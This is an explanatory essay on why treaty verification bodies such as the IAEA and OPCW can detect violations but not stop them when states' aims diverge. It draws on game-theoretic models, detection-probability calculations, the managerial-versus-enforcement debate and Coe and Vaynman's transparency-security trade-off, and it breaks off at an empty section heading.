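# Verification and monitoring bodies in multilateral agreements, and why they fail when the parties' aims diverge

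## What verification bodies do and what it means for parties' aims to diverge

Many treaties that limit weapons have a body that checks whether the parties comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material in civilian use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons. Other treaties rely on a commission of two governments or on inspectors who answer to the United Nations Security Council, and some have no inspectors.

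Verification bodies have found violations several times. Stopping a violation is harder, because these bodies have no police and get their powers from the governments they check. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear non-compliance to the Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Russia and China cast two of the three votes against. Both countries hold a veto in the Council.

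Verification bodies can detect a violation and still be unable to stop it, and a common explanation is that the parties' aims diverge. Testing this requires a clear account of what the bodies do and a definition of "diverging aims" precise enough that some cases could count against the explanation.

### Four steps, followed through one case

Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, a 2005 survey of who decides on arms control violations, separates monitoring from verification. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification is judging from those data whether a party is meeting it. Ifft places that judgment at the political level, but it usually involves both specialists, who compare the data with the rule, and governments, which vote. Because the two groups can disagree, it helps to keep "verification" for the specialists' comparison and to call the governments' formal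 decision a compliance finding. Enforcement is whatever penalty other parties then impose on the violator.

Suppose a state joins a ban on chemical weapons and declares 1,000 artillery shells in one depot, all of which it must destroy.

To monitor a stockpile of shells, inspectors count them, seal the doors and install cameras. A year later they return and count 700. The state's records show that it has destroyed 260, which should leave 740, so 40 shells are unaccounted for.

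**Verification.** The forty missing shells could be a clerical error, could have leaked and been burned by a depot commander without paperwork, or could be in a hidden reserve. The inspectors interview staff and take samples at the burn pit, but they do not pronounce anyone guilty. Ifft writes that inspection teams under US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep relations in the field calm and partly because the final judgment might need information from elsewhere. Similarly, under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, informs the Executive Council of doubts it could not resolve with the state.

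**Compliance finding.** The matter now passes to diplomats on the Executive Council, which has 41 members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a finding even if nobody disputes the count.

**Enforcement.** The Council can ask the state to put things right by a set date, inform all parties, or recommend measures to the Conference, where every party has a seat. In grave and urgent cases, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. None of these steps reveals the forty hidden shells by itself. That requires the state's consent or pressure from governments, which have to bear the consequences of applying it.

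A government that wants to keep the shells can resist at whichever step is easiest. It can bar the inspectors or forge the incineration records. If those fail, it can ask its allies on the Council to vote no, or accept the finding and endure the sanctions.

Ifft argues that an international organisation may know enough to declare a state in non-compliance but should be careful about certifying compliance, because inspectors may not have visited the relevant site. If the inspectors traced all forty shells, they would have accounted for the declared stock but learned little about an undeclared second depot.

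### Satellites and inspectors

The two main ways parties monitor each other are national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it uses to watch another state from outside. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) classes them as intelligence activities and says that in most two-party arms control treaties, each side also promised not to hinder the other's, for instance by deliberately hiding objects. On-site inspection puts people inside the other state's facilities.

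The choice between on-site inspection and national technical means affects what a treaty can ban. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear tests around 1960, they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The two arms agreements of 1972 also relied only on national technical means. They limited missile launchers and missile defence sites, which are large and stay in one place. On-site inspection entered US-Soviet nuclear arms control with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

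Mayhew and colleagues list several forms of inspection. Inspectors make short-notice visits to check whether a declared facility holds what the state said it holds. They make planned visits to witness events such as the destruction of missiles, and they monitor some factories permanently to track what leaves. They use challenge inspections for places where there should be no banned items. Satellite images might show trucks leaving the shell depot at night, but inspectors would have to go inside to count the remaining shells, and they would need a challenge inspection to reach the second depot.

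Satellite data belong to the state that collected them, so other governments may not have seen the evidence when they vote. The United States is far ahead in such systems, Ifft writes, and smaller countries have complained that the advantage is unfair. Because intelligence services also guard their sources, a state may direct inspectors to a suspicious building without explaining how it knows, which makes the tip less credible. A government that would rather not believe an accusation can often say truthfully that it has never seen the evidence. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran; many smaller states end up relying on the inspectorate.

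### Who checks and who decides

| Design | Members | Powers | Who decides on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing inspectorate: IAEA | Member states, with a 35-seat Board of Governors | Inspects nuclear material and facilities under agreements with each state | The Board, by a majority of those present and voting |
| Standing inspectorate: OPCW | All parties, with a 41-seat Executive Council | Inspects declared sites; carries out challenge inspections | The Council, by two-thirds of all its members |
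| Two-party commission: US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties | The two parties | Discusses data and complaints; has no inspectors of its own | Each party judges the other |
| Body created by the UN Security Council: the two commissions for Iraq, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | Staff who answer to the Council | Investigates and eliminates one country's banned weapons | The Council, where five permanent members hold a veto |
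| Treaty with no inspectorate: Biological Weapons Convention | 187 parties in 2024 | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council | Each party for itself, then the Council if a party complains |

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The Agency itself can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend the rights of membership. These penalties hurt a state only to the extent that it values the Agency's help or its own membership.

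Voting rules alone can decide a case. The IAEA's 35-seat Board adopted its September 2026 resolution on Iran with 23 votes. Under the OPCW's rule of two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one. By contrast, an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 members) vote to stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page.

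*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that no autonomous organisation collected data or settled disputes under the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties. Each government did its own analysis and brought its questions to the commission. According to Ifft, the Security Council's bodies had clear lines of authority. The Security Council's decisions also bind states, while those of the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's Council do not.

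The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2024) but no inspectors, and the words "verification" and "enforcement" don't appear in its text (UNIDIR, *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, 2019). A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. As of 2019, no party had asked the Council to investigate. Russia did so in October 2022, with allegations against Ukraine and the United States, after a consultative meeting of the parties ended without consensus (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022).

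In every row of the table the decision ends up with governments, so what governments want has to enter the analysis.

### Three kinds of problem

Political scientists describe these preferences with simple games. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, ranks four outcomes for each party: both keep the limit, both break it, only that party breaks it, or only the other party does. In the tables below, 4 is a party's best outcome and 1 its worst. A's rank comes first in each cell.

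In an assurance problem, every party prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and breaks the rule only if it fears that others will. Oye calls this by its traditional name, Stag Hunt.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B complying. If we treat the ranks as amounts for illustration, keeping the limit gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Breaking it gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping the limit is therefore better when *p* is above one half. The exact threshold depends on these invented amounts, and a party that would suffer badly from being the only one to disarm would need a higher *p* to keep the limit. Credible monitoring can solve this problem without any enforcement, because A will keep the limit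 if it is confident enough that B will.

The parties face a Prisoners' Dilemma, a mixed-motive problem in which each prefers mutual restraint to no restraint but would gain most by cheating while the others comply.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by breaking the limit whether B complies (4 instead of 3) or not (2 instead of 1), so learning that B complies does not remove A's temptation. Monitoring helps only if detection has consequences. If the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, A's threat to stop complying may be enough to keep B compliant, since B's payoff would otherwise drop from 3 to 2.

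**Deadlock.** At least one party prefers no restraint to mutual restraint. This table differs from the Prisoners' Dilemma only in B's ranks.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Two of B's payoffs have swapped, so B now ranks the bottom right cell, where both parties abandon the limit, above mutual compliance. A's threat to abandon the limit if B cheats therefore no longer deters B. Better cameras would show A more of what B is doing but would not change B's choice. Only a penalty from outside the agreement, such as sanctions by third states, could change it, and those states have their own aims. A third state that neither has nor wants the banned weapons may still prefer that an ally go unpunished.

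In the strict sense, parties' aims diverge when they are in deadlock, meaning that there is no agreement both prefer to none. Parties in a mixed-motive problem also conflict, because each would like to cheat while the other complies, but there is an agreement that both prefer to none, and a verification body can help protect it.

Oye advises analysts who observe conflict to "think Deadlock" before asking why the parties missed a mutual gain. This advice is useful, but if the only evidence for deadlock is that the agreement failed, then the claim that diverging aims cause failure is true by definition and explains nothing. Evidence about aims has to come from elsewhere, such as what a party built, gave up or argued for internally before the dispute began.

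That evidence can be hard to read, because governments disguise deadlock as a technical objection. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify such a ban, but one analysis of its position concluded that many of the officials opposed any ban. According to the chapter, though, most arms control proposals also raised some real worries about verification, and it was never clear how far the stated concerns were sincere or a pretext. The objection alone therefore does not show which kind of problem the parties face.

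### Aims that change, and enemies that share one

A party can sign with the preferences of the Prisoners' Dilemma and later develop those of deadlock. A new government may take office, a war may begin, or a weapon that once looked useless may start to look necessary. The treaty's text and the inspectors' powers stay the same. The party can withdraw openly, but the last table shows that it might stay because B's best outcome is still the one in which A keeps the limit and B does not. If B remains a member, denies the violation and contests every report, it may hold A to the limit for some years longer. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after five years of public accusation and denial, and Podvig and Woolf doubt that either government was by then in a position to defend the treaty.

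General hostility between parties differs from incompatible aims on what the treaty regulates. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades, with opposed alliances and missiles aimed at each other. Yet both apparently believed, Podvig and Woolf write, that limits on nuclear forces gave them predictability and lowered the risk of war. They let each other's inspectors into missile bases. Conversely, two friendly governments can deadlock over a tariff if one believes in self-sufficiency and prefers mutual protection to open trade, to adapt an example from Oye.

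The Cold War record is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons that Podvig and Woolf give. Some of the treaties set limits at force levels that both sides would probably have chosen anyway, so neither had much to gain by cheating and verification was easy. The treaties that did require deep cuts, the INF Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, came after relations had begun to improve. Hostility therefore probably does matter, if only because it affects how each side interprets an ambiguous photograph and can, over time, change what each side wants from the treaty. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular limit will hold, which depends on whether each party would, at that moment, rather have the limit than not.

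## When monitoring can sustain cooperation and when it cannot

Scholars have disagreed since the early 1990s about how many treaties face a mixed-motive problem, in which each government is tempted to cheat while the others comply. If few do, a verification body mainly needs to help governments that already intend to comply, but if many do, it has to catch governments that cheat, and somebody has to penalize them.

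### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely set out to violate a treaty. They assume that governments tend to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove this. Anyone counting kept and broken promises would have to decide, for instance, how much credit Iraq deserves for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. The opposite view, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance. They also find it plausible because officials, who have no time to reconsider every obligation, follow the rule by default, and because their government negotiated the treaty to suit its interests.

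Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time large changes take. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet defences against missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory. The United States did not react when the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American lawyers also used the treaty's grey areas. The Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence under secret internal rules meant to keep the tests legal, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

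A government's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty covers private conduct. Any government can refrain from exploding a bomb in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide requires regulating power stations and drivers, which takes laws, trained staff and money. Such changes also take years, so many parties will be short of the target at an early check even if all of them are trying to meet it.

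If these are the usual causes, the usual remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes describe military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers going about ten miles an hour over the limit. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years but never seriously considered leaving the ABM Treaty, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

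Critics named this approach the managerial school. It makes some allowance for diverging aims. Chayes and Chayes write that where breaches of a treaty are endemic, the real problem is probably that the original bargain did not reflect the interests of the governments bound by it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The managerial school's best case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. It required parties to cut their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half of 1986 levels by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

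Chayes and Chayes report that four years after governments signed the Protocol, only about half the parties had fully met the duty to report their annual CFC consumption. The parties appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the missing reports were from developing countries that did not know how to collect the data. The parties provided technical help, and reporting improved. The Protocol was also the first treaty under which the parties agreed to give developing countries significant funding towards the extra cost of complying, and they created the Multilateral Fund for this purpose in 1990.

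The Protocol's non-compliance procedure follows the same approach. A committee of ten parties looks for an amicable solution, and a government that expects to miss a target can report itself. The parties can respond by offering assistance, issuing a formal caution or suspending some of the government's rights under the treaty. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties supported conditional international funding for its phase-out and restricted its exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

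The Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Governments had reasons to join and cooperate beyond the help they received. The parties could withhold funding from a government that stopped cooperating, and the Protocol bars them from trading in the controlled chemicals with states outside it.

### Treaties that are easy to keep

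Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply and rarely punish each other, but they dispute the inference that punishment is unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones they will find easy to keep.

Downs and colleagues use the analogy of a school board member who has cut the orchestra's rehearsals. She attends concerts, counts very few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier pieces. A difficult piece corresponds to a deep treaty, and they define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

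By this measure, many treaties that parties complied with were shallow. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded in 1994 that the Protocol merely recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the early reductions came before governments had ratified it.

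That objection is stronger against the 1987 treaty, which required halving consumption, than against the complete phase-out that followed. The phase-out was a much deeper commitment, and developing countries joined in it. The fund may explain part of this, because a government that receives money to replace its refrigeration plants gives up less by complying. Assistance can therefore make a deep treaty easier to keep, but this does not show that states keep demanding promises without any threat.

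The strategic arms treaty of 1991, START, is a harder case for Downs and colleagues. It cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, and it had no enforcement provisions. They hesitate to count it as deep cooperation because the baseline would be the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. Their doubt is fair, but it also shows that depth is hard to measure, which lets anyone defending the theory argue that a successful treaty must have been shallow.

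Trade is a better test because governments made the rules stricter in stages. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the parties authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues conclude that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement.

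They also reinterpret a favourite example of the managerial school. For more than twenty years, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges stayed at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Monitoring improved, because a missing tank is much easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. But port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because detection and punishment improved together, the case cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

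The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s provide the clearest examples of deliberate cheating. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Unclear treaty wording and lack of capacity explain little of this, since the navies knew what their ships weighed.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They still recommend studying enforcement, because governments know much more about how to punish a violation than about how to change what another government wants.

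### How good does detection have to be?

In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006) distinguishes two uses of verification: reassuring parties that comply and deterring parties that might not. Reassurance is enough in an assurance problem, but in a mixed-motive problem the monitoring body also has to deter violations. A simple calculation gives the chance of detection needed to deter them.

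Suppose that the parties face the same choice every year. For one of them:

- R is its yearly payoff when everyone keeps the limit.
- T is its payoff in a year when it cheats and the others comply.
- P is its yearly payoff when there is no agreement.
- *d* is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.
- *q* is the chance that the others detect its cheating in any one year.

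If the others detect cheating, they end the agreement for good.

A party that cheats this year gains T − R. If the others catch it, it receives P instead of R in every later year and loses R − P each time. It values next year's loss at *d*(R − P), the following year's at *d*²(R − P), and so on. These amounts add up to *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*). Since the party suffers this loss only if it is caught, the expected loss is *q* times that sum. Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when

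*q* × *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*) ≥ T − R

or, rearranged,

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − R) / [*d*(R − P)].

A party that plans to cheat every year until it is caught faces the same threshold, so patient cheating offers no way around it.

In the table, R is 3 throughout.

| T | P | *d* | Gain from cheating for a year | Future loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
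| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 8 | 1.125 (impossible) |
| 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |

When the temptation to cheat is modest, as in the top row, a party does better to comply even if cheating would go unnoticed for several years on average. When T rises to 9, the other parties need a 75% chance of detecting cheating each year to make compliance worthwhile. At 12, even certain detection cannot deter cheating, because the gain of 9 is larger than everything the party could lose afterwards. With these values of R, P and *d*, monitoring alone cannot sustain cooperation once T exceeds 11.

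The depth of an agreement affects the calculation through T, the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Their example varies the length of the punishment rather than the chance of detection, but in both cases the limit exists because the temptation grows faster than the benefit.

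In the bottom three rows of the table, P approaches R, which means a party is less attached to the agreement. The temptation stays at 2, but the required chance of detection rises from 0.5 to 1 and then above 1, which is impossible. In deadlock, where P is higher than R, the cheat benefits when the agreement ends, so no chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. Each party has its own payoffs, so one party in deadlock is enough to defeat the arrangement, however much the others value it.

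Leaders' views of P also change over time. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China did not think that having no arms agreement would do serious harm. The Cuban Missile Crisis had persuaded Cold War leaders that it would, and nothing comparable had happened since. If he is right, P had moved closer to R for all three countries' leaders, and better inspection technology would not have reversed that.

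If a party would lose too little by being caught cheating, an outside penalty can make up some of the shortfall. If third states would impose sanctions worth 10 on a party caught cheating, the party in the third row would risk losing 18 instead of 8, and a detection chance of 0.5 would be enough. The same penalty could restrain a party in deadlock, but only if it also applied to open withdrawal, because otherwise the party would leave.

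### Assumptions behind the calculation

The condition settles part of the dispute between the two schools. Chayes and Chayes hold that a high probability of discovery deters cheating even without any prospect of sanctions. In the calculation this can be true, because losing the agreement may be punishment enough, but only if there is a real prospect that the other parties will end it. In the top row, if they would respond to only half of the violations they detect, the required chance of detection doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If they would respond to only one in five, even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

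In a treaty between two states, the injured party can retaliate by no longer complying, which hurts mainly the cheat, but in a treaty with a hundred parties this would also hurt the 98 that did nothing wrong. Downs and colleagues attribute this point to the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, and the managerial school uses it to argue against punishment. It is also a reason to doubt that multilateral treaties can rely on the threat of retaliation. According to Downs and colleagues, political leaders also keep trade penalties low partly because they expect to want to break the rules themselves one day.

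False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the others wrongly conclude that an honest party has cheated, and end the agreement. Even if nobody cheated, the agreement would last only about twenty years on average. An honest party would then have less future cooperation to lose, so the required chance of detection in the top row would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Governments therefore have a sound reason to ask for strong evidence before they act, but those that would rather not act can also use this as an excuse.

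The calculation also assumes that the payoffs stay the same from year to year. That suits tariffs or emissions, where a state that cheats gains a little each year and loses the gain when the others respond. The assumption may not hold for a weapon if one year of secret work would give a state a decisive military advantage. The others might then be unable to punish that state, so it would have little future loss to fear. Detection would be of little use unless inspectors found the work before it was finished.

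In practice, *d* and *q* can also change. A government that expects to lose office next year may care little about payoffs ten years away, which lowers *d*. The value of *q* depends on how hard the cheating party tries to hide its violation and where the inspectors look, choices that theorists study separately in the one-shot inspection game.

### A longer future makes terms harder to settle

The condition implies that parties that care more about the future should cooperate more easily. In the table, raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 sustains an agreement that perfect monitoring alone could not. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must also choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually rank the possible agreements differently. If an agreement will last a long time, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason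 to hold out for better ones.

For example, suppose two states can sign one of two agreements. One gives A 3.5 a year and B 2.5, and the other reverses these payoffs. Without an agreement, each gets 1. A can accept the worse agreement today, or refuse in the hope that B will give way. If *d* is 0.8, A would be willing to wait two years for the better terms but not three. If *d* is 0.95, A would wait up to nine years. B makes the same calculation, so the two could spend years without an agreement that both want.

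Fearon's argument suggests that negotiations can fail even when the parties agree that a treaty is worth having, because they hold out over whose version to adopt. A failed negotiation therefore does not necessarily mean that no workable inspection system existed or that the parties were in deadlock. The argument also suggests a further selection effect. Agreements exist only where the parties managed to settle the terms, so their compliance record is weak evidence about disputes that never led to a signed agreement.

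Parties can disagree about inspection itself. The test-ban talks in which the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year broke down over the number. Chayes believes that a lower American demand might have produced a ban on all nuclear tests. If so, disagreement over how closely to monitor compliance prevented a treaty that might have served both sides.

Weisiger describes similar behaviour in more recent relations between the great powers. Officials who seem eager for arms control invite the other side to ask for political concessions in return. He argues that some Russian officials might prefer to keep the revival of nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. He also argues that the more American officials emphasise the importance of the crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing, the more China can signal resolve by not answering. In both cases a government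 withholds something that would benefit it too, because the other side appears to want it more.

### Do treaties change behaviour or select the willing?

Statistical studies have difficulty showing whether a treaty changed its signers' behaviour, a problem Downs and colleagues raised. Signers may behave better than non-signers because of the treaty, or because the countries that signed were going to behave well anyway. A study can compare similar signers and non-signers, but some important differences, such as a government's intentions, do not appear in the data.

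Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem outside security. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement commit not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the article were more likely to keep such payments free. Von Stein reanalysed the question with a statistical model that tried to account for both observed and unobserved reasons for signing. She concluded that most of the apparent effect came from the conditions that led governments to sign, and that the legal commitment itself had little power to constrain them.

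Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem but objected to the assumptions in von Stein's model. When they matched signers with similar non-signers, they still found a substantial effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract governments already inclined to comply and make it harder for them to change course later. The exchange leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but it shows that a raw compliance rate is poor evidence for a treaty's influence, since the two sides studied the same countries and treaty and reached different answers.

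A much broader study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), reviewed quantitative research on treaties between more than two countries. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, and these covered 53 treaties.

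Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that some treaties may have done harm. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, linked it with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

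The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, by which they meant measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed any potential to improve results. Treaties with oversight or transparency provisions did no better than treaties without them.

This result supports Downs and colleagues more than Chayes and Chayes, and the repeated game predicts it if detection usually has no consequences. The team had already listed the comparison of enforcement mechanisms in its earlier research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which defined them more broadly to include "naming and shaming".

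But the study cannot show that adding sanctions to a given treaty would make it work, because governments choose which treaties have enforcement provisions. If they accept sanctions only when they already intend to comply, enforcement will look more effective than it is. If they reserve sanctions for deep treaties that are hard to keep, as Downs and colleagues would expect, it will look less effective than it is.

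The method of combining the results adds some uncertainty. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision. A large study therefore produces a higher value than a small study of the same effect, so the average of these values is a better guide to whether effects are detectable than to how big they are. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties without measurable effects may have received too little rigorous study.

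Security treaties are particularly hard to assess in this way. Few states have nuclear weapons programmes, and the most important outcome may be a weapon that a government decided not to build. The category also includes both treaties with large inspectorates and treaties with none, so an average across them is weak evidence of whether IAEA inspections deter a particular government.

According to Poirier and Hoffman, studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiation changes what governments regard as normal, a process close to the one that Chayes and Chayes describe. Selection could produce the same pattern, since a government that has already decided to change its policy may sign a treaty at about the same time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need evidence of what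 governments planned before negotiations began, and few governments publish it.

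## Why states refuse or limit inspection

The chance of detecting a violation depends partly on the suspected state, which decides how much inspectors may see. Even a government that is complying with a limit may restrict inspections, although proof of its compliance helps to preserve the agreement, because inspectors also see things unrelated to the limit that a rival may be able to use.

Access that proves a state's compliance may also expose its secrets or targets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

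### A model of access

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A fears that state B will arm. The two also disagree over something they could divide, such as territory or influence, and they bargain over it in every period. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either acts against B, for instance by attacking or by building up its own forces, or offers B a share of what they dispute.
2. B decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
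3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on new weapons.
4. If that effort succeeds, A sees the new weapons. If it has not succeeded yet, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B admitted monitors.

Without a deal B arms, because new weapons would let it demand a larger share. A may respond with an attack or with weapons of its own. Both would be better off if B agreed not to arm and A gave it a larger share in return. B will keep such a deal if

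*d*[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)]S ≥ *ds*G − *c*

where

- *d* is the weight B gives to the next period, as before.
- *s* is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapons.
- *q* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer as a reward.
- G is how much better off B would be with the weapons than if A caught and punished it.
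- *c* is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose that *d* is 0.9, S is 0.5, G is 3 and *c* is 0.1. If *s* is 0.1, A needs about a 31% chance of detecting cheating to deter B. If B's engineers are twice as likely to succeed, so that *s* is 0.2, A needs a 97% chance. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than one that is new to it.

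If state A's satellites and spies can detect enough violations by state B, B need not admit anyone. Otherwise B has to admit A's inspectors, who learn how to attack a base while checking it for banned missiles. A deal therefore has to give A enough access to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather use what it learns to attack than keep the deal.

The table gives an invented example in which A needs a 60% chance of detection and the deal is worth 6 to A.

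| Access | Chance of detection | Value to A of attacking, if few secrets are nearby | Value to A of attacking, if many secrets are nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Declared factories | 45% | 3.5 | 5 |
| Factories and some military bases | 65% | 4 | 7 |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 5 | 9 |

If few secrets are nearby, the deal works with either of the two highest levels of access, since A would detect enough and still prefer the deal to an attack. If many secrets are nearby, those levels make an attack worth 7 or 9 to A, which is more than the deal. At the lower levels B is safe, but A detects too little. No level of access then satisfies both states, so they make no deal.

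How many secrets inspectors might see depends on the weapon and the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants, while assembly is quick and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. Inspection also exposes fewer secrets in a country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the government.

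### Why hostility is not enough

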